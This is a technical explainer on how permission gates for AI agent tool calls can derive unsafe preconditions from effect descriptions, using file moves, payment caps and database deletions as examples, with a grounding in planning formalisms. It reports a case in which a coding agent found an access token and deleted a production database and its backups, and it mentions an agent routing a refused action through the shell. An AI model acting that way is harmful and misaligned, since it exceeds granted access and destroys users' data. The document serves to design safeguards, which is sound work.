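# Specifying action effects and unsafe preconditions for AI agent tool permissions

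## Tool calls, permissions and states

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a program that also lets the model act through tools, which are functions that search the web, edit files, query a database, send email or move money. Tool permissions determine which of these functions the agent may use without asking anyone. Most products set permissions by tool name, sometimes with a pattern for the tool's arguments. This is simple to set up, but the same call can be harmless at one moment and very damaging at another, depending on which files exist, how much money has already gone out, or what a database record is connected to. A more demanding approach is to specify what each tool changes in the world, then use that to work out when a call could do harm.

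*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. On each pass, the model plans and decides whether to call a tool. If it does, the surrounding software runs the tool and feeds the result into the next pass. A tool call has a name, arguments and a result. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the name is `get_weather`, the argument is the location "New York", and the result is text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The model only writes the request, which ordinary software may or may not carry out.

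The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Agentic AI Foundation). By the time the fifth version of the specification came out in July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools and publishes a list of them. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments, which might require a location to be a string. The schema does not specify what the call will change, but tool authors can add hints about it.

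Permissions are checked after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example. Its documentation describes three kinds of rule: an allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule prompts the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule for every command beginning with `aws` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if a narrower rule allows it. Because Claude Code itself enforces these rules, instructions in the prompt can affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes a similar arrangement for a code editor, with a default for each tool.

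A gate is a program that sits between an agent and a tool and allows, refuses or escalates each proposed call. Escalating usually means asking a person. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) also lets the gate substitute a different action. Its definition requires the gate to decide before the action commits, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### What a name leaves open

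The Open Group's *mv* (2024) specifies that the effect of the Unix command `mv draft.txt report.txt`, which moves a file, depends on what is already at the destination. If nothing there is named `report.txt`, the command renames the draft. If `report.txt` is a directory, the command moves the draft into it. If `report.txt` is an existing file, the draft replaces it and the old contents are lost, though in some cases the command prompts first, such as when the existing file is write-protected and someone is at a terminal. GNU's *mv*, the version common on Linux, also replaces existing files by default, but the option `-n` turns this off. A permission rule for `mv` covers all of these cases, even if the rule matches only this exact command.

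Payments have the same problem, with a number in place of a file. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money, under a policy that caps the total sent to any one recipient in a day. If the cap is 500, a transfer of 120 to a supplier that would be allowed at nine in the morning would breach the policy at four in the afternoon if another 400 had gone to that supplier in between, even though the tool, recipient and amount are identical. A rule on the argument could refuse any single transfer above 500, but it would allow five transfers of 120 to the same supplier in one day, for a total of 600.

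*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the hosting company Railway's account of a deletion in April 2026. A customer's coding agent, while working on something unrelated, found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request for the storage volume that held the customer's production database. A request to delete a scratch volume would have looked the same, because the only argument was an identifier (here beginning `3d2c42fb`) and Railway's interface treated staging and production alike. The deletion also removed the backups, which were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway later recovered the database.

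Passing an argument that only refers to data stored elsewhere is normal, even good, engineering. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, tools that need to keep state between calls should return an opaque identifier, because structured ones encourage guessing. For example, a shopping server creates a basket, returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and expects that string with each later call, while the basket's contents stay on the server. But a gate that receives only the call cannot distinguish an empty basket from one with a thousand items.

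Argument patterns can also miss commands because the same command can be written in many ways. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with `git push` does not catch `git -C . push`. It lets users write deny and ask rules, but not allow rules, on the value of a single parameter, because one such value "wouldn't establish that the call is safe overall". Better parsing can fix some of this, but not the case of the moved file, because even a gate that parses the command perfectly has no information about what is at the destination. The remaining option within this scheme is to ask a person about everything doubtful, but Doshi and colleagues point to evidence that people who get too many confirmation requests become habituated to them.

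### State, effect, constraint and trace

The three examples lack the state, which is the set of facts about the world that matter to the decision. For the move, these are which files exist and which of them anyone needs. For the payment, the state is the total already sent to that recipient today. For the deletion, it is what the volume is for and whether a copy exists elsewhere. A state includes only the facts that somebody chose to put in it, and a fact they left out can't affect any later decision.

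An action is one call with its arguments filled in. Ray defines it as an action type together with data, so a transfer of 120 and a transfer of 130 are different actions of the same type. An effect is a change that an action causes in the state, so an action's effects depend on what the state includes. An example from Doshi and colleagues illustrates this. A calendar agent has tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals what the appointment is in an email to colleagues. Listing the events changed nothing in the calendar, so it had no effect if the state covers only the calendar. If the state also records what private information the agent has read, the listing did have an effect, which matters here because the agent went on to disclose that information.

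A safety constraint is a condition on states that must never be broken, such as "no recipient gets more than 500 in a day" or "no protected document loses its contents". It rules out states similar to what System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in aircraft, vehicles and similar systems, calls hazards. The STPA handbook, as reproduced by the Eclipse Foundation, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Safety constraints are appealing largely because they don't mention tools. The daily cap applies whichever tool moves the money, including one installed later.

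A breach of a safety constraint happens at a definite moment, which isn't true of a duty with no deadline. If every payment must eventually get a confirmation, to use another of Ray's examples, one can never say that the duty has been broken, because the confirmation may still arrive.

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's calls, with their arguments and results. It can sometimes stand in for the state, but the two are different. The gate in Ray's model decides from the history of committed actions plus the proposed one. That is enough for the daily cap, because the gate keeps a running total of transfers to each recipient each day. The total is correct as long as all the money goes through the gate. If a colleague pays the same supplier from the bank's website, the trace omits the payment and the total is too low. The mismatch between trace and state is worse for files, because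 other programs create and remove them all the time.

### Whether a call can run and whether it can do harm

"Precondition" can refer to two different conditions. The executability precondition must hold for an action to run at all. A flight booking with a departure date in the past fails this test, and under MCP the server returns an error that the model can read and correct. The unsafe precondition describes the states from which an action could break the safety constraint. Programmers usually mean something like executability when they talk of a precondition, and it is easy to mistake a valid call for a safe one.

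The designer of a database decides what happens when someone deletes a row that other rows refer to. The manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, gives the example of a shop with a table of products, a table of orders, and a table of order items that refers to both. The manual uses the setting RESTRICT for products, so deleting a product fails as long as any order item refers to it. It uses CASCADE for orders, so deleting an order also deletes its items. The same fact about the state, that other rows refer to this one, can therefore make a deletion impossible or make it remove more than it appears to. CASCADE is reasonable here because items mean little without their order. Whether their loss counts as harm depends on the safety constraint, and an accountant who has to keep records of every invoiced item would want a different constraint from a developer clearing out test data.

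The description of one of MCP's own reference tools mixes up the two conditions. According to the directory page Glama's *move_file*, the filesystem server's `move_file` tool will fail if the destination exists. The code on the same page validates the two paths and then calls the standard function `fs.rename`. According to Bun's *fs.rename*, a JavaScript software maker's documentation of that function, it overwrites an existing file and raises an error only if a directory is in the way. A model, or a person writing permission rules, who trusts the tool's description will conclude that `move_file` can't overwrite an existing file, when in fact it can.

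Engineers often deal with a dangerous call by making it fail when the unsafe condition holds, as RESTRICT does. In the Railway case, Abdelwahab explains, the agent had found a token with access to everything in the customer's account. With a token limited to the staging environment, the call would have returned an error. Railway instead changed the call's effect, so that a deleted volume now stays recoverable for 48 hours. Like RESTRICT, a gate sets a condition that must hold before the call runs, but it does this from outside the tool, so nobody has to rewrite the tool.

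### Where the gate's condition comes from

Someone has to supply that extra condition, and the design discussed here derives it in three steps. The first is to write an effect description for each tool, a machine-readable statement of what the action changes and under which conditions. Formal languages for this exist, most of them from research on automated planning. The second step is to state the safety constraint, and the third is to derive each tool's unsafe precondition from its effect description and the constraint. When the agent proposes a call, the gate fills in the actual arguments, looks up the current state and checks whether that precondition holds.

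In the payment example, transferring *v* to a recipient raises that recipient's total for the day from *s* to *s* + *v*. The constraint is that this total never exceeds the cap *c*, so the call is unsafe exactly when *s* + *v* > *c*, or equivalently when *s* > *c* − *v*. With a cap of 500, a transfer of 120 is unsafe if more than 380 has already gone to that recipient that day.

The effect description for the file move needs two cases. If the destination is an existing directory, the file moves into it under its old name and replaces any file there with that name. Otherwise, the file takes the destination's name and replaces any file that had it. All other files stay the same. If the constraint is that no protected document may lose its contents, the move is unsafe when the destination is a different, protected file, or a directory that already holds a different, protected file with the same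 name as the file being moved. The second case is easy to overlook when writing a rule by hand, but it follows from the effect description and the constraint. Moving a protected document to an unused name is safe, though a cautious rule about names would probably have blocked it.

Safety engineers have used a similar approach for some time. In STPA, an unsafe control action always includes a context. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example of a computer that commands a shift into Park while the vehicle is moving. The command is the action, and "while the vehicle is moving" is effectively its unsafe precondition. *FSTPA-I*, a formal framework from 2013, is even closer to the three steps. The engineer supplies only the state variables and their possible values, the timing properties of the control actions and the safety constraints. The aim is for software tools to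 then do part of the hazard analysis. The framework focuses on systems whose variables take a finite set of discrete values, so it suits a gearbox better than a file system.

The alternative is to write rules about calls directly, as nearly everyone who sets agent permissions today does in some form. These rules can be more detailed than a list of tool names. Doshi and colleagues derive rules from a hazard analysis and sort them into four groups: data flows or call sequences that the gate always blocks, those it requires, those it allows, and those that need a person's confirmation. A conservative policy for their calendar agent would block any email after the agent has listed the events. A gate can check this rule from the trace alone, without any information about the calendar. But the rule also blocks every harmless email after the agent has looked at the calendar, and sending such emails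 is most of the agent's purpose. Runtime shields, the gates that researchers have built to check an agent's actions as it works, mostly use rules of this type.

Hand-written and derived conditions can run in the same place. Claude Code, for example, lets developers add a check called a hook, which Anthropic's documentation says runs before the permission rules and can refuse a call outright. Someone writing rules by hand has to work out which calls could cause harm for every pairing of a tool with a kind of harm, and nothing alerts them if they miss one. With effect descriptions, the conditions are derived mechanically, and a new tool needs only one new description, however many constraints there are. But a derived condition is only as good as the inputs to the derivation. If someone had copied the published description of `move_file` into an effect description, the derived condition would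 have treated every move onto an existing file as safe, because the description implies that such a move can never happen.

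## Describing what an action changes

Most notations for describing effects come from automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Both a planner and a gate have to predict what an action will do before it is carried out. The basic format dates from STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), a planner for a robot that went through doorways and pushed boxes. STRIPS represents a state as a set of facts in logical notation, such as `AT(B, b)` for "box B is at location b".

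### Adding and deleting facts

An action in STRIPS has a name with parameters, a precondition, a delete list of facts that stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true. For `push(k, m, n)`, in which the robot pushes object *k* from *m* to *n*, the precondition is that the robot and the object are both at *m*. The delete list contains these same two facts, and the add list contains the facts that the robot and the object are at *n*. The precondition is an executability precondition, so it specifies only when the robot can push the object, not whether it should.

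To predict the result, the planner fills in the parameters, removes the facts on the delete list from the state and inserts those on the add list. Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as

```
s′ = (s − eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺
```

where *s* is the state before the action, *s′* the state after it, *eff⁻* the deleted facts and *eff⁺* the added ones. Deletion comes first, so a fact on both lists is true afterwards. A fact on neither list stays as it was, which gives every action a frame condition that nobody had to write out.

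Fikes and Nilsson put on the delete list any fact that "might no longer be true". A deleted fact may therefore still be true, but the planner should stop relying on it. They also allow deletion by pattern. The `goto` action may leave the robot facing a new way, so it deletes `FACING($)`. The dollar sign matches any direction, so whoever describes the action doesn't need to know which way the robot was facing.

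Facts inferred from other facts need more care. If two boxes stand at neighbouring locations, the planner may infer that they are next to each other, but this stops being true when one of them moves. STRIPS stores each inferred fact with the basic facts it depends on, and checks that those still hold before using it. For an agent, such a fact might be "the backup is up to date", which depends on when the file and the backup last changed. Editing the file should cancel that fact, even though a description of the text editor would probably not mention backups.

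### Effects that depend on the state

The two lists are fixed once the parameters have values, so in plain STRIPS each of the three outcomes of `mv` (moving into a directory, renaming, replacing) would need a separate action. That works for a planner, which chooses among the actions, but not for an agent, which makes a single call whose outcome depends on the state.

*ADL* (Pednault, 1989) describes a language more expressive than STRIPS but less expressive than the situation calculus, a logic. ADL effects can be conditional and can apply to every object of some kind. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, has both features. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, count PDDL among the most used ways of encoding planning tasks.

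In the manual's first example, taken from Pednault, a dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside are at home. The goal is to get the briefcase and the dictionary to the office while the paycheck stays at home. Moving the briefcase also moves every object inside it. PDDL expresses this with the keywords `forall`, which covers every object, and `when`, which limits the effect to objects inside the briefcase. In `(when P E)`, if *P* is true before the action, then *E* is true after it. If *P* is false, the action still runs, but without that effect. A plan that doesn't account for the briefcase's contents will therefore still run, but it will take the paycheck to the office. A database deletion with CASCADE has the same form, because deleting an order also deletes every order item that refers to it.

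PDDL can also describe changes to numbers. In one of the manual's examples, pouring one container into another sets the second container's contents to the sum of the two amounts before the action. The running total in the payment example works the same way.

A PDDL model consists of two files. The domain file defines the actions and the predicates, which are the kinds of fact that can be true or false. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A gate could use a domain file unchanged, but it would look up the current state instead of reading an initial one, and it would have a safety constraint instead of a goal.

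Ghallab and colleagues include safety constraints in the language, such as one that forbids a software agent to delete files that are not backed up on tape. But they test the constraint only at the end of a plan, so the agent may violate it midway and repair the damage later. A gate needs a stricter test, because the agent may never reach the repair. They also hold the agent responsible only for new violations. If everyone can already read a file that should be private, the agent does not have to fix it. A gate needs a similar rule, or a single old violation would make every later call look unsafe.

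### The move call in full

The file move from the previous section needs only a few predicates. `named(f, n)` means that file *f* has the name *n*, `dir(n)` that *n* is a directory, and `inside(f, n)` that *f* is in directory *n*. `intact(f)` means that the contents of *f* still exist. A further predicate, `protected(f)`, marks the files that must not be lost, and no tool changes it. In PDDL, `move(a, d)` is then:

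```
(:action move
  :parameters (?a - file ?d - name)
  :precondition (intact ?a)
  :effect (and
    (forall (?n - name)
      (when (not (= ?n ?d))
        (and (not (named ?a ?n))
             (not (inside ?a ?n)))))
    (when (dir ?d)
      (inside ?a ?d))
    (when (not (dir ?d))
      (and (named ?a ?d)
           (forall (?f - file)
             (when (and (named ?f ?d) (not (= ?f ?a)))
               (and (not (named ?f ?d))
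                    (not (intact ?f)))))))))
```

The opening `forall` removes file *a* from wherever it was. If *d* is a directory, *a* is now inside it. Otherwise *a* takes the name *d*, and any other file with that name loses the name and its contents. PDDL has no delete list, so effects use `not` to delete facts. As in STRIPS, whatever the effect leaves out stays the same, which here includes every directory and every file other than *a* and the one it replaces.

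Suppose file R is named `report.txt`, and the agent moves file D from `draft.txt` to `report.txt`. A gate evaluates the conditions in the current state and gets ordinary STRIPS lists, with `named(D, draft.txt)`, `named(R, report.txt)` and `intact(R)` deleted and only `named(D, report.txt)` added. If `report.txt` were a directory, the call would delete `named(D, draft.txt)` and add `inside(D, report.txt)`, and no file would lose its contents.

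For simplicity, this version assumes that only one copy of each file exists, so a file is permanently lost when another replaces it. It also assumes that when a file moves into a directory, no file there already has the same name.

### One axiom for each kind of fact

The convention that unmentioned facts stay the same was an answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating concisely everything that an action leaves unchanged. For example, sending an email leaves every file, calendar entry and supplier's daily total unchanged. A person takes this for granted, but in ordinary logic it does not follow from a statement that the message arrived.

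*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), an earlier technical note on the planner, describes a system by Cordell Green that lacked the convention. Each action needed special axioms for whatever it did not affect. After every step by the robot, the system might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been. *KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) estimates that *A* actions and *F* kinds of fact need about 2 × *A* × *F* such statements, so an agent with 40 tools and 50 kinds of fact would need about 4,000.

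Green's system used the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the history of actions so far. The expression `do(x, s)` is the situation that results from doing action *x* in situation *s*. A fluent is a fact that can change, and it takes the situation as an extra argument, so `dir(d, s)` means that *d* is a directory in *s*. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, gave the logic a compact solution to the frame problem, with one successor state axiom for each fluent:

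```
F(do(x, s))  ≡  γ⁺(x, s) ∨ ( F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, s) )
```

Here γ⁺ stands for all the ways an action can make the fluent *F* true, and γ⁻ for all the ways it can make *F* false. *F* is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object breaks if someone drops it and it is fragile, or if a bomb explodes next to it, and repairing it makes it whole again. After any action, the object is broken if the action broke it in one of these two ways, or if it was already broken and the action did not repair it. The rule therefore does not need to list the actions that have no effect on whether the object is broken.

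For the contents of a file, with `move` as the only tool that can destroy them, the axiom is:

```
intact(f, do(x, s))  ≡  intact(f, s) ∧
    ¬∃a,d [ x = move(a, d) ∧ ¬dir(d, s) ∧ named(f, d, s) ∧ f ≠ a ]
```

There is no γ⁺ because moving a file never restores lost contents. The right-hand side refers only to the state before the action, so regression, which means working backwards from a harm to its preconditions, is mostly substitution.

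PDDL groups effects by action and the situation calculus groups them by fact, but the content can be the same. According to *On the Relative Expressiveness of ADL and Golog*, Claßen and colleagues showed in 2007 how to translate PDDL domains into theories of this kind. PDDL is probably easier for tool authors, since each can describe one tool without looking at the others. A security reviewer might prefer the axiom for `intact`, which lists every known way of losing a file in one place. The logic is still in use. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) combines successor state axioms with separate axioms for when an action can run.

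Both notations rely on the strong assumption that the author has listed every effect. Leaving an effect out amounts to claiming that it never happens, which leads a planner to produce a plan that fails and a gate to allow too much. The assumption is even harder to defend when others act on the same files. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, which covers axioms about which actions can cause a given change, suggests that the ultimate limitation may be the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which facts. Such agents include a colleague who deletes a file and a nightly clean-up job.

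### Indirect effects

Suppose an agent emails someone whose mailbox forwards everything to a private account. The obvious description of the tool call lists one effect, that the recipient now has the message. Forwarding also puts a copy in the private account, and accounting for such indirect effects is the ramification problem.

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, studied the indirect effects of actions using a model of a power plant's water supply. One of the model's constraints is that if the pump is on, and both the pump and the power supply are working normally, water enters a container called the header. When an operator turns on the pump, three equally small further changes would satisfy this constraint: water enters the header, the power supply fails, or the pump fails. Only the first is the intended effect, so looking for the smallest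 change, though a natural method, isn't enough to identify the indirect effects. The forwarding rule has the same ambiguity, since a program could also satisfy "if this mailbox forwards and has the message, the private account has it" by concluding that the mailbox has stopped forwarding.

McIlraith solves this by reading such a constraint in one direction, from cause to effect. An automatic procedure then combines the constraints with the direct effects ahead of time to produce successor state axioms. The procedure applies only if the dependencies between facts contain no loops, such as two mailboxes that forward to each other.

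PDDL's axioms, which define some predicates in terms of others, can handle this. Ghallab and colleagues define "above" recursively for a stack of blocks: a block is above another if it rests directly on that block or on something above that block. The same pattern defines which mailboxes a message to a given address will reach. The email call then needs a conditional effect that adds the message to each of those mailboxes. Defining possession of the message itself by an axiom would be a mistake, because deleting the forwarding rule would then remove the private copy from the model even though it was still in the private account.

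None of this helps if the person writing the description hasn't thought of forwarding. The sender usually can't see the recipient's forwarding rules, so a cautious description might treat sending to any outside address as a possible disclosure to unknown people.

### Calls that fail for an unlisted reason

An email call can fail because the address is malformed, the attachment is too large, or the provider has suspended the account over a billing dispute. An action has more conditions for success than anyone can write down, which is known as the qualification problem. Some of these conditions follow from constraints on the state. In McIlraith's plant, for example, the pump and manual filling must not both be on, so starting either one requires the other to be off. Other conditions don't follow from such constraints. PDDL has a flag for actions whose preconditions are not fully known, and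 a planner can use these actions only in a few standard contexts where they are sure to work.

A failure that isn't listed in a tool's effect description can make a later call unsafe, even if the failed call changes nothing. Suppose a file may be deleted only if a backup exists. The agent calls a backup tool, but the disk is full and the tool returns without making a copy. If the gate updates its record from the effect description alone, it will record a backup that doesn't exist and allow the deletion. The gate should instead update its record from the call's result or, if the result is unreliable, check directly that the backup exists.

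An action that fails partway can leave a state that its description doesn't allow. Moving a file between two disks usually means copying it and then deleting the original. If the process stops between those steps, two files exist where the description of `move` allows only one.

### Footprints and uncertain outcomes

A full effect description takes work to write, and for many tools a footprint may be enough. A footprint lists the resources that a call reads and writes, as patterns over its arguments. For `move(a, d)`, the call reads whatever is at *d* and writes the old location of *a*, the name *d* and anything under *d*. Everything outside the write patterns stays the same. STRIPS used an early form of this idea in `FACING($)`, which marks facts that may change without giving their old values.

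A footprint is easy to write because the author doesn't have to work out what the new values will be. If the safety constraint concerns only files under `contracts/`, a gate can allow a move of `notes.txt` into `archive/` without reading either directory. A move into `contracts/` overlaps with the constraint, but the footprint can't show whether it is harmful, so the gate needs the full description or a person's decision.

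A footprint that is too wide causes needless refusals, while one that is too narrow lets harmful actions through. For a database deletion with CASCADE, the write pattern has to include the dependent rows as well as the row named in the call. Links between files cause a similar problem, because a write to a harmless-looking name may change a file under `contracts/`. If a shell tool accepts any command, its footprint is everything its user account can write, which is accurate but too broad to be of much use.

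Some calls can also end in more than one way. If a payment request times out, the money may or may not have moved. The update formula can't describe this because it gives exactly one next state, and PDDL's 1998 manual rules out "or" in effects. The general solution is to describe an action as a relation, which is a set of pairs that each match a state before the action with a possible state after it. A transfer of *v* pairs a recipient's total of *s* with both *s* + *v* and *s*. The transfer is unsafe in a state if any of the possible next states breaks the constraint.

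If total transfers to a recipient are capped at 500 and 300 has already been sent, a transfer of 120 is safe. If that request times out, the total is either 300 or 420, so a retry could bring it to 540. A gate that counted only confirmed payments would allow the retry because it would still count the total as 300.

The situation calculus has a notation for such relations. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) describes a language in which `Do(δ, s, s′)` means that program δ, started in *s*, can end in *s′*. A program may contain a choice that the description leaves open, such as "the payment goes through, or nothing happens". A footprint is also a relation of this kind, pairing each state with every state that agrees with it outside the write patterns. A gate can therefore use precise descriptions for some tools and footprints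 for others, and apply the same safety test to both.

### Choosing the vocabulary

The choice of predicates limits which harms can be derived. The description of `move` above records which files are inside a directory but not their names there. If the directory already holds a protected file with the same name as the incoming one, the real command replaces the protected file, but in the model the move only adds another `inside` fact. The harm cannot be derived from this description because its predicates cannot express a name clash. The example assumes there are no clashes to keep it short. A real gate would have to check for clashes, or record full paths and look up more of the file system on every call.

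An action's effects also depend on what each predicate applies to. Here `protected` applies to the file, so the file stays protected when it is renamed. Many real policies protect a path instead. Under such a policy, moving a contract out of `contracts/` would remove its protection without destroying anything, and the next call could overwrite it.

Tools with different names can also do the same thing. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, note that email, web requests, a browser, a shell and a remote agent may all leak the same data. They call two actions effect-equivalent when their effects are equal, and require controls to cover every route to an effect. A rule against emailing customer records leaves the other routes open. If the vocabulary has a predicate for "this party has received this data", each tool's description can state when the tool has that effect, and a single constraint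 on the predicate covers all the tools.

Requiring two actions to have exactly the same effects is too strict. An email leaves a copy in the sender's outbox and a web request doesn't, so under a detailed enough vocabulary, no two tools would be equivalent. Two actions are equivalent for a particular constraint if they have the same effect on the predicates it mentions.

The arguments need the same treatment as the tool names. In Zheng and Yang's example, a gateway approves a payment to `alias:merchant:9`, and a faulty or compromised component later replaces the alias with an attacker's bank account. The operation is still `payment.transfer`, so a list of permitted tool names lets it through. An effect description that names only the alias would also miss the change. The description has to name the receiving account, and the gate has to check that account after the alias has been resolved.

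A coarser vocabulary is easier to maintain but may merge actions that should stay separate. Banihashemi and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to simplify planning domains for a stated purpose, for example by merging `book_hotel` and `book_airbnb` into one action for booking accommodation. The merged action is detailed enough for a constraint on the number of nights, but not for a constraint on money the user can't get back if one booking is refundable and the other isn't. The model generally produced useful results in simple settings, but it was better at merging actions than at simplifying the facts that go with them.

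## Working back from harm to the states where a call is unsafe

Regression turns a condition on the state after an action into a condition on the state before it, so that the new condition holds before the action exactly when the original will hold afterwards. Applied to a violation of the safety constraint, it gives a rule that a reviewer can read before any call is proposed, such as "a move onto an existing file is unsafe". A gate could instead use the effect description to predict the result of each proposed call and test the constraint on the prediction, but this checks only one call at a time and doesn't produce a rule to review.

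In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) describe a robot that is about to drop an object C and ask whether C will be broken afterwards. Their successor state axiom for `Broken` is the one from the previous section without the bomb. With `drop(C)` as the action, the axiom's right-hand side simplifies to `Fragile(C) ∨ Broken(C)`, which a program can evaluate by looking up whether C is fragile and whether it is already broken.

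### Regression through a single call

To find the states in which a call with one possible outcome does harm:

1. Write the harm as a condition on the state after the call.
2. Replace each fact that the call can change with the condition, on the state before the call, that makes the fact true afterwards. Leave every other fact as it is.
3. Simplify.
4. Add the executability precondition, because a call that cannot run cannot do harm.

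For the file move, the harm is that some file loses its contents. Take a particular file *f* and start from `¬intact(f)` after the call. Replacing `intact(f)` with the right-hand side of its axiom from the previous section, with `move(a, d)` as the action, gives a condition on the state before the call:

```
¬( intact(f) ∧ ¬( ¬dir(d) ∧ named(f, d) ∧ f ≠ a ) )
```

Moving the outer negation inwards splits it in two:

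```
¬intact(f)  ∨  ( ¬dir(d) ∧ named(f, d) ∧ f ≠ a )
```

The part on the left covers a file that was lost before the agent did anything. Only new damage counts against the agent, so the gate also requires `intact(f)` before the call, which rules that part out. The move itself can run only if *a* exists. The result is:

```
intact(a) ∧ ∃f [ intact(f) ∧ f ≠ a ∧ named(f, d) ∧ ¬dir(d) ]
```

In words, a single move destroys a file exactly when *a* exists, *d* is an existing file, and *d* is not *a* itself. The last condition lets the gate allow a move of `report.txt` to `report.txt`, which is harmless. If the constraint covers only protected files, `protected(f)` joins the conditions inside the brackets. Step 2 leaves this condition unchanged because no tool changes whether a file is protected.

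None of these steps depended on which files exist. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) points out that regression only manipulates symbols, and its result does not depend on the state in which someone later evaluates it. A program can therefore derive the condition once, when somebody installs the tool, and leave *a* and *d* as variables for the gate to fill in at each call.

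Many pairs of tool and constraint need no check. For example, sending an email never changes `intact`, so the same steps produce `intact(f) ∧ ¬intact(f)`, which no state satisfies. Rintanen, in *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning*, uses this kind of test to find invariants, properties that hold in every state a planner can reach. An action cannot break a property if regressing the property's violation through the action gives a condition that contradicts what already holds.

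### The same rule in planning and programming

Plain STRIPS has the simplest version, because its effects are fixed lists. For a set of facts *conj* that should hold after action *a*, Tuan, Baral and Son, in *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information*, write the rule as

```
Regress(conj, a) = conj + Prec(a) − Add(a)
```

The rule removes from *conj* the facts that the action adds, since the action will make them true, and inserts the action's preconditions. Suppose a planner wants box *k* at *n* and box *j* at *p*, and the last step is for the robot to push *k* from *m* to *n*. Before the push, the robot and *k* must be at *m*, and *j* must already be at *p*. The rule assumes that the action deletes nothing in *conj*. If the action does delete one of those facts, it can't achieve *conj* from any earlier state.

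Reiter's regression operator handles whole formulas, including those with "not" and "there exists". *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection* (2012) defines it clause by clause, which comes to:

```
Regr( F after α )  =  right-hand side of F's axiom, for action α
Regr( ¬φ )         =  ¬Regr(φ)
Regr( φ ∧ ψ )      =  Regr(φ) ∧ Regr(ψ)
Regr( ∃x φ )       =  ∃x Regr(φ)
```

Only the top line makes a substitution. The other lines carry it through the rest of the formula, as happened with the negation in the file example. The user of the operator separately adds the condition that the action can run.

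Rintanen defines the same operation for PDDL with its variables filled in. He replaces each fact *F* in the condition with "the effect makes *F* true, or *F* is already true and the effect does not make it false", using the `when` clauses in the action's description to determine when the effect makes *F* true or false. He proves that the resulting formula holds in exactly those states where the action can run and will lead to a state satisfying the original condition.

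Pednault's version for ADL gives names to the two halves of that sentence. A causation precondition covers all the ways an action can make a fact true, and a preservation precondition covers the states in which the action does not destroy it. Penberthy and Weld, in *UCPOP*, explain both with the briefcase example. Moving briefcase B from *m* to *l* preserves the fact that object *u* is at *v* under this condition:

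```
¬[ (u = B ∧ v = m)  ∨  (u ≠ B ∧ v = m ∧ In(u)) ]
```

A paycheck at home therefore stays there when the briefcase is moved, as long as it is not inside. The planner UCPOP detects that moving the briefcase threatens the goal of keeping the paycheck at home. It makes "the paycheck is not in the briefcase" a new goal and adds a step to take the paycheck out. A gate doesn't plan, but it could return the failed preservation precondition with its refusal. An agent told that another file is already named `report.txt` can choose a different name, whereas a refusal with no explanation might lead it to try the same thing through the shell.

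The table below shows the equivalent notations. In every row, *F* is true after the action if the middle entry holds, or if *F* was true before and the right-hand entry holds.

| Notation | The action makes *F* true | The action does not destroy *F* |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | *F* is on the add list | *F* is not on the delete list |
| Reiter's axioms | γ⁺ | ¬γ⁻ |
| Pednault's preconditions | causation precondition | preservation precondition |
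| Rintanen's rule for PDDL | some effect that adds *F* applies | no effect that deletes *F* applies |

Many safety constraints require something to stay true, such as a file remaining intact or a record remaining private, so the right-hand column usually matters more for a gate. In the file example, the preservation precondition of `intact(f)` is the negated bracket `¬( ¬dir(d) ∧ named(f, d) ∧ f ≠ a )`. The move is unsafe for an intact file when this precondition is false.

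This condition is called the weakest precondition (Dijkstra, 1975, *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*), the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees a given result. For an assignment, one finds it by replacing the variable with its new value in the condition that should hold afterwards. For the daily cap on transfers, `sent := sent + 120` turns `sent ≤ 500` into `sent + 120 ≤ 500`, which gives the limit of 380 derived earlier. Stricter conditions would also guarantee the result, but they rule out safe calls. If the gate required `sent = 0`, for example, it would refuse every transfer after the day's first.

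An effect description in the style of the previous section contains no loops, so the substitution that computes the weakest precondition always finishes. However, someone has to make sure the description matches the code. The weakest precondition could instead be computed from the tool's source code, but *FuzzFeed* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) notes that no procedure can do this in every case for code with loops.

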